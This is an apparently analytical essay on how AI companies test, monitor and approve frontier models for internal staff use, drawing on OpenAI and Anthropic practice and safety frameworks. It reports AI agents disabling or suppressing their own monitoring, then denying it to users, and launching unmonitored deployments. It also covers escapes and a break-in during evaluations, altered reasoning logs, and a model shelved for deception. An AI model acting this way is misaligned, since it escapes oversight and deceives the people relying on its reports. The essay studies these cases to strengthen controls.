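If a monitor wrongly pauses 1% of sessions, the 50 staff in the example face ten false alarms a day in total, and the 5,000 staff face 1,000. A central team spending five minutes on each of those 1,000 would need 83 hours a day, or more than ten people working full time. If users check their own sessions instead, each spends an average of one minute a day. That is much easier to absorb, but users want their tasks finished, and some will know only what the agent has told them. A reasonable compromise is to let users clear minor alerts and send serious ones to someone else.

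Making a monitor more sensitive produces more false alarms. When Anthropic let its monitor write out its reasoning before reaching a verdict, the monitor detected 93% of successful secret tasks on one test, up from 70%, but it also flagged 1% of ordinary internal traffic, up from 0.3%. People reviewing logs can filter out some of the extra flags, but if a monitor interrupts staff three times as often, they may dismiss its alerts without reading them.

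OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, with large differences between workloads. If the 20% applied to all $2,400 of computing that its median researcher used each day in October, monitoring would cost $480 a day for that researcher. Monitoring only a sample of sessions would cost less, but the monitor could not interrupt the sessions left out.

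Both kinds of monitoring work best when a model writes out what it is thinking. OpenAI acknowledged a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, according to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*. That makes the simulation on 54,000 tasks harder to interpret. Astra received half as many serious flags, which may be because it behaved better, because monitors were less able to follow its reasoning, or both.

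### The August pauses

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. The safeguards in that account applied to staff use of one model, but the break-in came from agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. In August, the company acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and the main reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered all the training and other work in which models used tools.

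Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was unimpressed and described paying close attention to agents' logs as "101 of agent monitoring" in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI's August statement says that immediately after the incident, the company stopped using its most advanced models on research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It fairly quickly restored a restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. This was in addition to the two-week pause in reinforcement learning.

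By 18 August, the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI was using smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour before going ahead. Many workloads involving Astra were also waiting to move to more secure environments, and safety and alignment work had priority. Prioritising this work makes sense because a pause would otherwise stop the research that the company needs to end the pause safely.

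OpenAI also widened its monitoring, requiring it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol used tools. For Astra, OpenAI required monitoring of any tool use.

The August measures did not prevent another escape. OpenAI disclosed one in late September and paused training for the second time in three months, according to Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which slowed some of its training after its own incidents, had previously argued that there would be no immediate need to pause as long as its safeguards were followed.

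A company that opens access in stages should apply the same limits to every use of a checkpoint. While 50 staff use a model under close supervision, the same model may also be running in hundreds of evaluations with its safeguards off. If the company monitors only the staff's use, it has not really restricted the model to the first stage of access.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents doing routine engineering work weakened the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) gives a detailed account.

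In the first, which OpenAI dates to 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to build evaluation tasks from staff feedback on the company's chat system. The researcher told it not to post messages there during the search. When the monitoring stalled, the agent initially decided that this instruction did not apply to safety alerts. A second agent working under it agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then reversed its decision and had the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received them. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

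OpenAI discovered the second case on 6 October, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An agent running GPT-6 Astra was changing a program to match a reference version. Another agent had told the Astra agent never to disable the monitor, but the Astra agent gave a looser instruction to an agent working under it. Both treated the looser instruction as permission to remove the monitor. When the user asked the Astra agent whether it had removed the monitor, it said no.

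OpenAI did not give either case its highest severity rating, the only one that pages the security team immediately, and nothing stopped either run automatically. The company had also seen several cases in which an agent started a new deployment with monitoring switched off, so the original agent was still monitored but the work it had started was not.

Anthropic had acknowledged a similar weakness in April, writing that its log review had "some simple ways to disable monitoring". It thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit them, partly because the model did not mention them when asked to guess where the monitoring was weakest. OpenAI's cases suggest that this test is too narrow. Neither agent needed to search for a weakness, because the monitoring was part of the software it was working on.

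OpenAI already required an automated reviewer for all internal use of Codex. After the incidents, it instructed the reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a documented safety argument for how it monitors each type of workload, and to automatically shut down any workload that doesn't meet this requirement. These changes are better than giving the agents another instruction, since Astra already had one. A company can also plant a harmless test alert at an unpredictable time each day and check that a person receives it. In the first case, such a test might have revealed within a day that no alerts were arriving.

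OpenAI says it does not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour. The agents may have followed their other instructions too eagerly, which the company calls "benign" over-persistence, or they may tend to avoid monitoring in particular. To find out, OpenAI plans to compare closely matched tests, rerun the agents from the same point, and examine their internal activity. If the models do tend to avoid monitoring, a clean record from an earlier stage of access is weaker evidence that they behaved well.

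### How much internal use goes unmonitored

The essay *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* argues from public materials that companies don't monitor most internal use, and that outsiders should assume this unless a company says otherwise. It recommends that companies at least record all internal use of their most advanced models, analyse the records and follow up on worrying patterns. It predicts that companies will need systems that can intervene in real time as models become more capable.

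Anthropic's log review covered most agent use, so its figures do not support the broadest version of this claim. But coverage was thin outside the most common agent tools. The monitor that read both prompts and responses sampled only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. Log review also left out reinforcement learning, which had its own monitors, and most evaluations. Anthropic kept records of most evaluations, so people could investigate later, but this did not alert anyone at the time. In August, log review still did not cover every employee or all use on sensitive computing clusters, according to the cybersecurity commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

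Two researchers at GovAI, a think tank, made a related criticism in September. Alan Chan said that AI companies often run models internally before much safety testing and without internal safeguards. He thought this might have contributed to recent incidents, but named no specific case. Gioino notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged part of the problem. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring used on public versions when they attacked outside systems.

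Chan also called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". His colleague Sam Manning said the agents in the Hugging Face case had tried to alter the records of their reasoning. Companies therefore need to store logs where agents cannot change them.

There is less public information about other companies. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published companies' answers to a survey about internal use. xAI said it kept records of all internal use for at least 30 days, but selected none of the survey's options for analysing those records or monitoring use live. It had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment. The Chinese company Zhipu AI said it kept records, analysed all internal use and monitored it live. OpenAI referred to its published framework, which called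 for additional safeguards during development once a model reached the highest level of capability. These are the companies' own descriptions, and they predate the incidents of 2026.

Thirty days is too short a time to keep logs. Anthropic found the earliest of its cybersecurity incidents about seven months after it happened, and only because it still had the transcript. A company that had deleted its logs after a month would not have known what to investigate. Storing logs costs little compared with running a live monitor, but logs may contain private data and company secrets, so the company also has to restrict who can read them.

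### Learning from real use

The main objection to staged access is that it exposes the company to untested behaviour. Staff become the testers, and some of the harm may be permanent. OpenAI's long-running model caused only a minor leak, but the company could not undo it once competitors had used the leaked method.

OpenAI replies that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so testing must continue during limited use, with the ability to pause or go back to an earlier version. Experience at both companies supports this. But both have now seen models keep trying to get around obstacles, and a company should not rely on staged access to find problems it already has reason to expect.

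The early stages need to withhold permissions that would let an agent cause irreversible harm. But if the agent cannot publish anything during the first stage, a clean record from that stage is little evidence of how it would behave once it could. The company can instead introduce each dangerous permission separately, giving it first to a small group even when everyone already has the model, and require a person to approve every use until there is enough evidence to relax the rule.

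## Sign-off and outside review

Someone has to decide when a new model moves from the testing team to the first 50 staff, and again when it moves to everyone else. The testers usually write a recommendation, and a more senior person or group accepts or rejects it. If the check lasts one day, this sign-off may have to come within two or three hours of the last result.

### What a recommendation should contain

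An approver needs to know what the team left out as well as what it found. A recommendation for a hypothetical company with 5,000 staff might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint tested | Exact identifier, with the instructions and tools the model had |
| Tests completed | 10 of 12, each compared with the previous model |
| Tests skipped or cut short | Long coding tasks stopped after 11 of 14 hours; no replay of the infrastructure team's work |
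| Failures | The model got around a network restriction in 3 of 400 long sessions |
| Remaining uncertainty | Other faults in long sessions could be as common as 1 in 130 |
| Conditions | 50 staff, isolated copies of code, no publishing, monitoring that can pause a session |
| Rollback plan | The old model stays available, and a named engineer can withdraw the new one within ten minutes |
| Recommendation | Open with limits for three days; one tester disagrees, and the statement is attached |

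The identifier matters because training may have continued during the tests. An engineer can calculate a short code, called a hash, from the model's weights. The hash changes if the weights change, so the company can use it to confirm that staff are getting the version the team tested.

Rolling back a model involves switching it off and reviewing the work its agents have done, because they may already have changed code, started jobs and prepared data for the next model. The company can find that work if it labels everything an agent produces with the checkpoint's identifier.

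The approver should also be able to tell a missing result from a good one. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence that its models could not yet automate research. The sample was small, and Anthropic's summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but mainly because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, which an approver would not have at sign-off.

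### The possible decisions

The approver has four main choices:

- open access, if every required test finished and no result crossed a limit;
- open access with limits, if the remaining doubts concern actions the company can block;
- extend the tests, if the answer to a specific question could change the decision and the team can get it by a stated time;
- retrain the model, if it has a fault that limits would not contain.

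Starting internal use with restrictions works better for some faults than others. Giving a model isolated copies of the code contains the damage if it deletes files carelessly, but restricting its permissions does little if it invents results, because staff will still rely on its answers.

The case for setting pass criteria in advance is clearest when a delay would lose a lot of work. Suppose a new model would make 5,000 staff 5% more productive, so each day of delay loses the equivalent of 250 working days. Another day of testing has a 2% chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise take 20,000 working days to repair. The expected saving is 400 working days, so the company should wait. But if the approver estimates the chance at 1%, the expected saving falls to 200 working days and the company should open access without waiting.

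Nobody can tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk in an afternoon, but the drawbacks of waiting are obvious. An approver who wants the model can therefore justify opening access by slightly changing a guess about the risk, without being dishonest. A rule such as "extend if any long test is incomplete" keeps the final decision from depending on that guess.

The criteria should also cover repeated tests. If a faulty model passes a test 30% of the time and the team keeps the best of three attempts, the chance of a pass rises to 66%. A test can fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as broken test software, so the team needs some freedom to rerun it, but should report every attempt.

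A precise criterion may still measure the wrong thing. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are discussing audits of AI companies before the science can support them, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. This is a good reason to revise the criteria between models but a weaker reason to drop them, since an approver without criteria would rely on judgement that depends on the same immature science and is also under pressure from the deadline.

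### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, because of the model's test results. It confirmed the decision on 28 September, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that people had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. Exceeding instructions can do the most damage in that kind of work.

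The decision concerned public release and is not evidence that OpenAI made its own staff wait for the test results or withdrew their access to the model afterwards. Jain did say that OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as after release.

Refusing internal use of a model would be harder in one respect than cancelling its launch. A company's researchers can keep using a model after its launch is cancelled, but they would lose access if internal use were refused, and their opinion may decide the matter.

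### Independence inside the company

Research leaders at Anthropic reviewed the findings before staff got access to Mythos Preview, and their own teams stood to gain from the model. They may well have judged it fairly, and few people were better able to understand the results. But a company that relies on approvers who stand to gain also needs people with different incentives to check their decisions.

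#### Internal audit

Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work, and they report directly to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish audits of models, of the technical systems around them, and of governance, which includes release gates and the power to override them. Auditing a model gives the most direct evidence about its abilities, but the audit requires scarce experts and its findings quickly go out of date. Such an audit may not be feasible for an unreleased model that keeps changing. Governance changes much more slowly than models do.

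Auditors can contribute little during a one-day check. They are more useful between checks, when they can review earlier sign-offs to see whether staff received the checkpoint that the team tested, who approved exceptions, and whether anyone finished the skipped tests. Gomez and colleagues point out that in-house auditors pose less risk to company secrets than an outside firm does, but their independence is more open to doubt.

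Some internal review already takes place. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions that Anthropic shared with METR a draft of an internal review of one of Anthropic's risk reports. Reviewing a finished report is easier to schedule than reviewing a decision that must be made the same day.

#### A veto for safety staff

A veto works much faster. If a safety specialist objects, access stays closed unless the people who want the model persuade someone more senior. The weakness is that the specialist's pay and promotion may depend on the executives waiting for access.

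Giving several people a veto makes it less likely that pressure on one of them will decide the outcome, but it also causes more delays. Suppose three specialists each have a 50% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a safe one. If they judge independently, at least one will block a dangerous model 88% of the time, but they will also block 14% of safe models. In practice they read the same results and share many assumptions, so both figures would be lower. If vetoes expired after 48 hours unless a senior person confirmed them, a mistaken veto would cause less delay.

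#### Notice to the board

Board directors are further from the project and can overrule the chief executive. But few could assess a technical recommendation in two hours, and a board that had to approve every checkpoint might soon do so out of habit. It would be more practical to send the board every recommendation at the time of the decision, and require its agreement only when managers want to override a failed criterion. If the board were notified a month later, it would have a record of the decision but couldn't change it.

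#### Whistleblowing

Whistleblowing can expose what a recommendation leaves out, such as a test that someone repeated until the model passed. It is unlikely to do so within a day, because an employee first has to discover the problem, find the right person to tell and decide whether to risk their career. It may do more good as a deterrent, since a manager has more reason to report a failed test if any tester can contact the board directly.

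Companies can also make disagreement more routine by letting testers attach a written dissent to the recommendation. Writing one takes minutes and doesn't require anyone to accuse a colleague of wrongdoing.

### How long outside testers have had

Outside testers have less reason than companies to want a new model in use, but companies have often given them little time to test it. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by Michael Chen (writing as miclchen), compiles published testing durations. Claude did the research and Chen spot-checked it, so some entries may contain errors. The survey leaves out models with no disclosed duration.

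| Model | Launch | Tester | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks, with access from four weeks before launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
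| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which assesses biological risks | 8 days |

Most of these periods are far shorter than the 20 business days in European guidance. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that testers with more time can design tests for the particular model, fix faults in those tests and rerun them. Twelve days before launch, Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6. It declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

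Chen measured access against public launch, so the figures don't show whether any testing came before internal use. The Future of Life Institute asked companies about this in its 2025 survey, and three answered. One said it had completed external tests before broad internal deployment, and another said it had completed them afterwards. The third said it had completed all its external tests for certain risks, including scheming and hacking, before deployment, but not all its other external tests. If these answers are accurate, outside testing before internal use is possible. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers had received early checkpoints of o3, but staff can use early checkpoints too, so this testing may not have come before internal use.

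UK AISI had only three working days with Opus 4.6, and a 24-hour gap would allow even less time. To contribute within a day, outsiders would need contracts, accounts and working test software in advance, and ideally a rehearsal on an earlier checkpoint. Charnock and colleagues recommend following common standards, so that there is less to negotiate each time, and appointing someone at the company to coordinate the work.

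They also distinguish between black-box access, where testers see only a model's outputs, and white-box access, where they can examine activity inside the network and retrain the model. They suggest the deepest access for models with a large jump in ability, or when a deployment decision depends on the results. Both conditions may apply to the first checkpoint of a much stronger model, when a company also has the most reason to worry about giving more people access to the weights.

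OpenAI's contracts with testers required written approval to publish and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, according to excerpts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). A tester who found a serious fault before internal use therefore could not have warned the public without the company's permission. OpenAI did not make payment depend on the results.

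### Reviewers who work inside the company

An embedded reviewer works inside the company and can, in principle, start as soon as a checkpoint is ready. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued for this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*. Apollo said that tests of a final checkpoint come too late, and that the risks of internal use depend partly on a company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders cannot judge from the model alone.

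METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier study of rogue deployments at four companies, used a similar arrangement, which included private information about each company's monitoring. The companies had no right to approve the report, but any of them could have withdrawn silently. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to staff during the assessment, which ran from 16 February to 16 March, but METR did not publish the report until May.

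#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was receiving employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

METR began work at Anthropic on 12 August to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. It took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

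METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted most of its key evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. A House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. On 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

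#### Four organisations at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give more detail.

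| Reviewer | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and data, through employee-like access | Its findings, with some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI: six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Two reports, with redactions; OpenAI must confirm anything that Apollo learned only from staff |
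| METR at OpenAI | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, with redactions and possible delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI: six weeks from early December | A few models, including at least one for internal use only, with their raw reasoning; selected alignment tests | A report on released models only, with redactions |
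| Goodfire at OpenAI | Activity inside models, to help monitor and debug training | Lessons and findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

None of these roles includes the power to withhold a model from staff, and none is specifically a check on a new checkpoint before internal use. Apollo will study training, evaluations and internal deployment, which come before and after the decision to allow internal use, but it will do so over four months. METR's first assignment at OpenAI concerns a single training run.

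METR's position at Anthropic comes closest, because a team with employee-like access could follow a one-day check as it happened. In the September pledge that led to the arrangement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess models and training, but he did not make internal use conditional on their agreement.

Unfortunately, Transluce's terms do not allow it to publish its findings on a model that OpenAI shelves before public release, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, even if staff used the model for months. The board's Safety and Security Committee will still receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take concerns to it directly.

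#### How independent are they?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that reviewers can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

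These restrictions matter more when time is short. An employee who knows that the team cut a test short could tell a reviewer in five minutes, but getting permission to do so might take longer than the check itself.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to the company socially, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges is right about authority, but METR has published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, including the one about its early warning threshold. METR published that conclusion 113 days after the mid-July date it concerned, too late to help anyone decide whether staff should have access to the models involved.

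An embedded team could contribute sooner if it kept a small set of tests ready for every new checkpoint. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has argued that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access. The company's recommendation could include the reviewers' results next to its own, with a sentence on whether the reviewers agree that internal access should open. Managers could still overrule the reviewers, but would have to do it knowingly and on the record.

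## What company safety frameworks require before internal use

A company's safety framework is its published policy on which risks it tests for and how it responds to the results. It should list the checks the company has promised to finish before approving a new model for internal use. Anthropic's policy does not require the 24-hour check the company ran on Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI describes tests that come before ordinary staff use, but in an account of its practices rather than in its framework. Neither company has announced a minimum time for testing before staff can use a model.

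### Anthropic and OpenAI compared

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025 and appears to remain in force. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fits the models the company builds (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it handles a model from training to release. A Japanese news article covers that document in detail (日本時事新聞, 2026, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*).

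| Question | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | OpenAI's framework, version 2 | OpenAI's November account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, if a model adds significant risk | Yes, mainly for the most dangerous models | Yes |
| What triggers action? | Anthropic's own finding that a model adds significant risk | A "High" or "Critical" level of ability | Moving a model out of isolated research |
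| Which tests must finish before internal use? | None | None tied to the start of internal use | Tests of alignment, and of how easily people can monitor the model |
| Is there a minimum time? | No | No | None reported |
| Who approves? | A designated officer, for "relevant" decisions | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | A safety review, which a board committee oversees |
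| What must the company publish, and when? | A Risk Report every three to six months, and an analysis of a riskier internal model within 30 days of the finding | Nothing timed to internal use | Test results at public release, and some incidents sooner |
| What happens if a model crosses a threshold? | Anthropic explains why the risk is justified, and promises a delay in two situations only | Safeguards before deployment at High, and during development too at Critical | OpenAI can stop training or cancel a release |

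These documents differ in how firmly they bind a company. A company that breaks a commitment in its framework has broken its own rules, but if it misses a stated goal or drops a practice, outsiders may have no commitment to hold it to.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Anthropic analyses a riskier internal model within 30 days | Commitment in its policy |
| OpenAI applies safeguards during development to a model at the Critical level | Commitment in its framework |
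| Anthropic keeps logs of all critical AI development and has AI models review them | Public goal, which Anthropic grades itself on |
| OpenAI requires safety documentation before continuing a large reinforcement learning run | Intention |
| OpenAI tests alignment before ordinary staff use | Practice that OpenAI describes |
| Anthropic runs a 24-hour check before internal use | Practice, with a promise in a system card to repeat it |
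| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research | Experiment announced in November |

The company can change even its commitments. California law requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the developers choose most of its contents. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint directors. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it can announce a rule and act under it on the same day.

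OpenAI's intentions for its safety documents are the least settled item in the table. In September, it said these documents should ideally be safety cases, structured, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power. It called this an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework for it.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's main rules on internal use concern what it must publish. In a Risk Report, the company describes the catastrophic risks from its models, the evidence about their abilities and behaviour, its safeguards and the risk that remains. It then says whether the benefits justify that risk. The first report appeared on 24 February 2026 and the second in August.

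Anthropic's reports must cover every publicly available model. They must cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that it could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. The risks must also concern either automated research or "high-stakes misalignment", in which a model with access to sensitive systems could sabotage something important. A model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research always qualifies.

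Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model meets this standard. It may make that determination well after staff begin using the model. If a company with this rule gives staff a model on 1 March and decides on 15 March that it is significantly riskier than earlier ones, the analysis is due by 14 April, 44 days after staff got the model. The company doesn't have to publish anything about the model if it never makes that determination and never releases the model to the public.

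If Anthropic gives staff a riskier model between two reports, it must also explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still seems reasonable. This may be the most useful rule in the policy for someone judging an earlier check. It gives the people who open access a reason to keep a proper record, because the company will later have to account for what they did.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report, then send it to the board and the Trust. Those two bodies must approve it only if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other companies already create.

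Anthropic must arrange an outside review of a report if the Trust asks for one, though that review may stay private. It must also do so if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Anthropic uses "highly capable" for models that meet either of two conditions:

- They could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
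- AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

Doubling is a demanding standard because gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double speed would bring two ninefold gains, for a combined 81-fold gain. METR's October estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up is close to double, but it covers only well-defined tasks, so it does not settle whether Anthropic has reached the threshold.

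Even if a model crossed the threshold, the framework would not require a test before internal use. The outside reviewers would receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. By then, staff might have been using the model for months.

### Does the policy require the 24-hour check?

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy requires no test to finish before staff can use a model, and its record of changes since February lists no such rule being added or removed. The version in force when staff gained access to Mythos Preview therefore almost certainly lacked one too. Anthropic chose to run the check, and its promise to repeat it is in the model's system card, not in the policy.

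The policy could indirectly bind Anthropic to the 24-hour check. If a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic has to keep it in place or report any significant change, usually in the next Risk Report. So if a report listed the check as a safeguard, Anthropic could not permanently drop it without disclosing the change. But it could skip the check on a new model and disclose this up to six months later.

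Internal use might also require approval from the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves "relevant" decisions about developing or deploying models, based on the company's risk assessments. Giving a much stronger model to thousands of agents would seem relevant. But the officer also interprets the policy, which doesn't define which internal deployments count or specify what evidence the officer must see before approving them.

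Anthropic has some reason to be wary of detailed testing rules. In 2024, its policy required a round of evaluations every three months, and it finished one round three days late. Anthropic (2026) says it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. It also stopped listing specific evaluations in advance because its best tests changed too often.

A gate need not pressure a team to finish by a set date, as a fixed deadline does, because internal use can't start until the team has finished its checks. The policy could name the questions that a check must answer, such as whether the model will help steal its own weights, and let the team choose the tests. It would also have to define when internal use starts, or staff could begin working with a checkpoint under another name while the check was still running.

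The policy's focus on catastrophic risk also leaves out less severe harm. Mythos Preview shut down colleagues' evaluations and published internal material, and neither incident came close to a catastrophe. Anthropic could correctly conclude that a model poses little catastrophic risk and still give staff an agent that damages their work. A company that wants to catch reckless behaviour has to include it explicitly in its check.

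### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force until February required the company to show either that a model's abilities were far enough below a danger threshold or that the safeguards for that threshold were in place. If it could not put the safeguards in place at once, it had to act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime. Anthropic had also committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did, so in principle it might have had to pause on its own.

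Version 3.0 removed that unilateral commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry include much stronger security and strong arguments that AI systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic says it will promote these measures but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

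Its main reason is competition. If one company pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful companies determine the pace of development, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic was also finding its old thresholds harder to apply. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". The new policy calls for an argument about the level of risk instead of a list of controls for future levels of ability, because Anthropic had found such lists too rigid.

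Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations, both involving highly capable models:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every competitor at that level is careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make such an argument. It will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

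Neither promise applies if a close competitor has weak safeguards. That may well be the most likely situation, and it is when pressure to skip a check would be greatest. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but this is not a promise to pause.

#### The criticism

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that the policy change broke commitments many people had counted on when making important decisions, and described flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that when they asked Anthropic employees about the company's promises, almost all of them called the policy an explicit commitment and said people should hold the company to it.

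The broken promise matters for checks before internal use because outsiders can rarely see whether a check took place and have to trust the company's word. They now know that Anthropic may withdraw a commitment when it becomes hard to keep. But an unconditional promise to pause might have failed when it was most needed, with Anthropic either breaking it under pressure or leaving AI development to less careful companies.

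Anthropic's argument about competition is strongest for a long pause and much weaker for a check that takes a day or two. A company would not lose its ability to do safety research by testing a model for 48 hours, even if every competitor skipped the test. Such a check therefore belongs among the things Anthropic plans to do regardless of what competitors do, and Anthropic could add one without restoring the old commitment.

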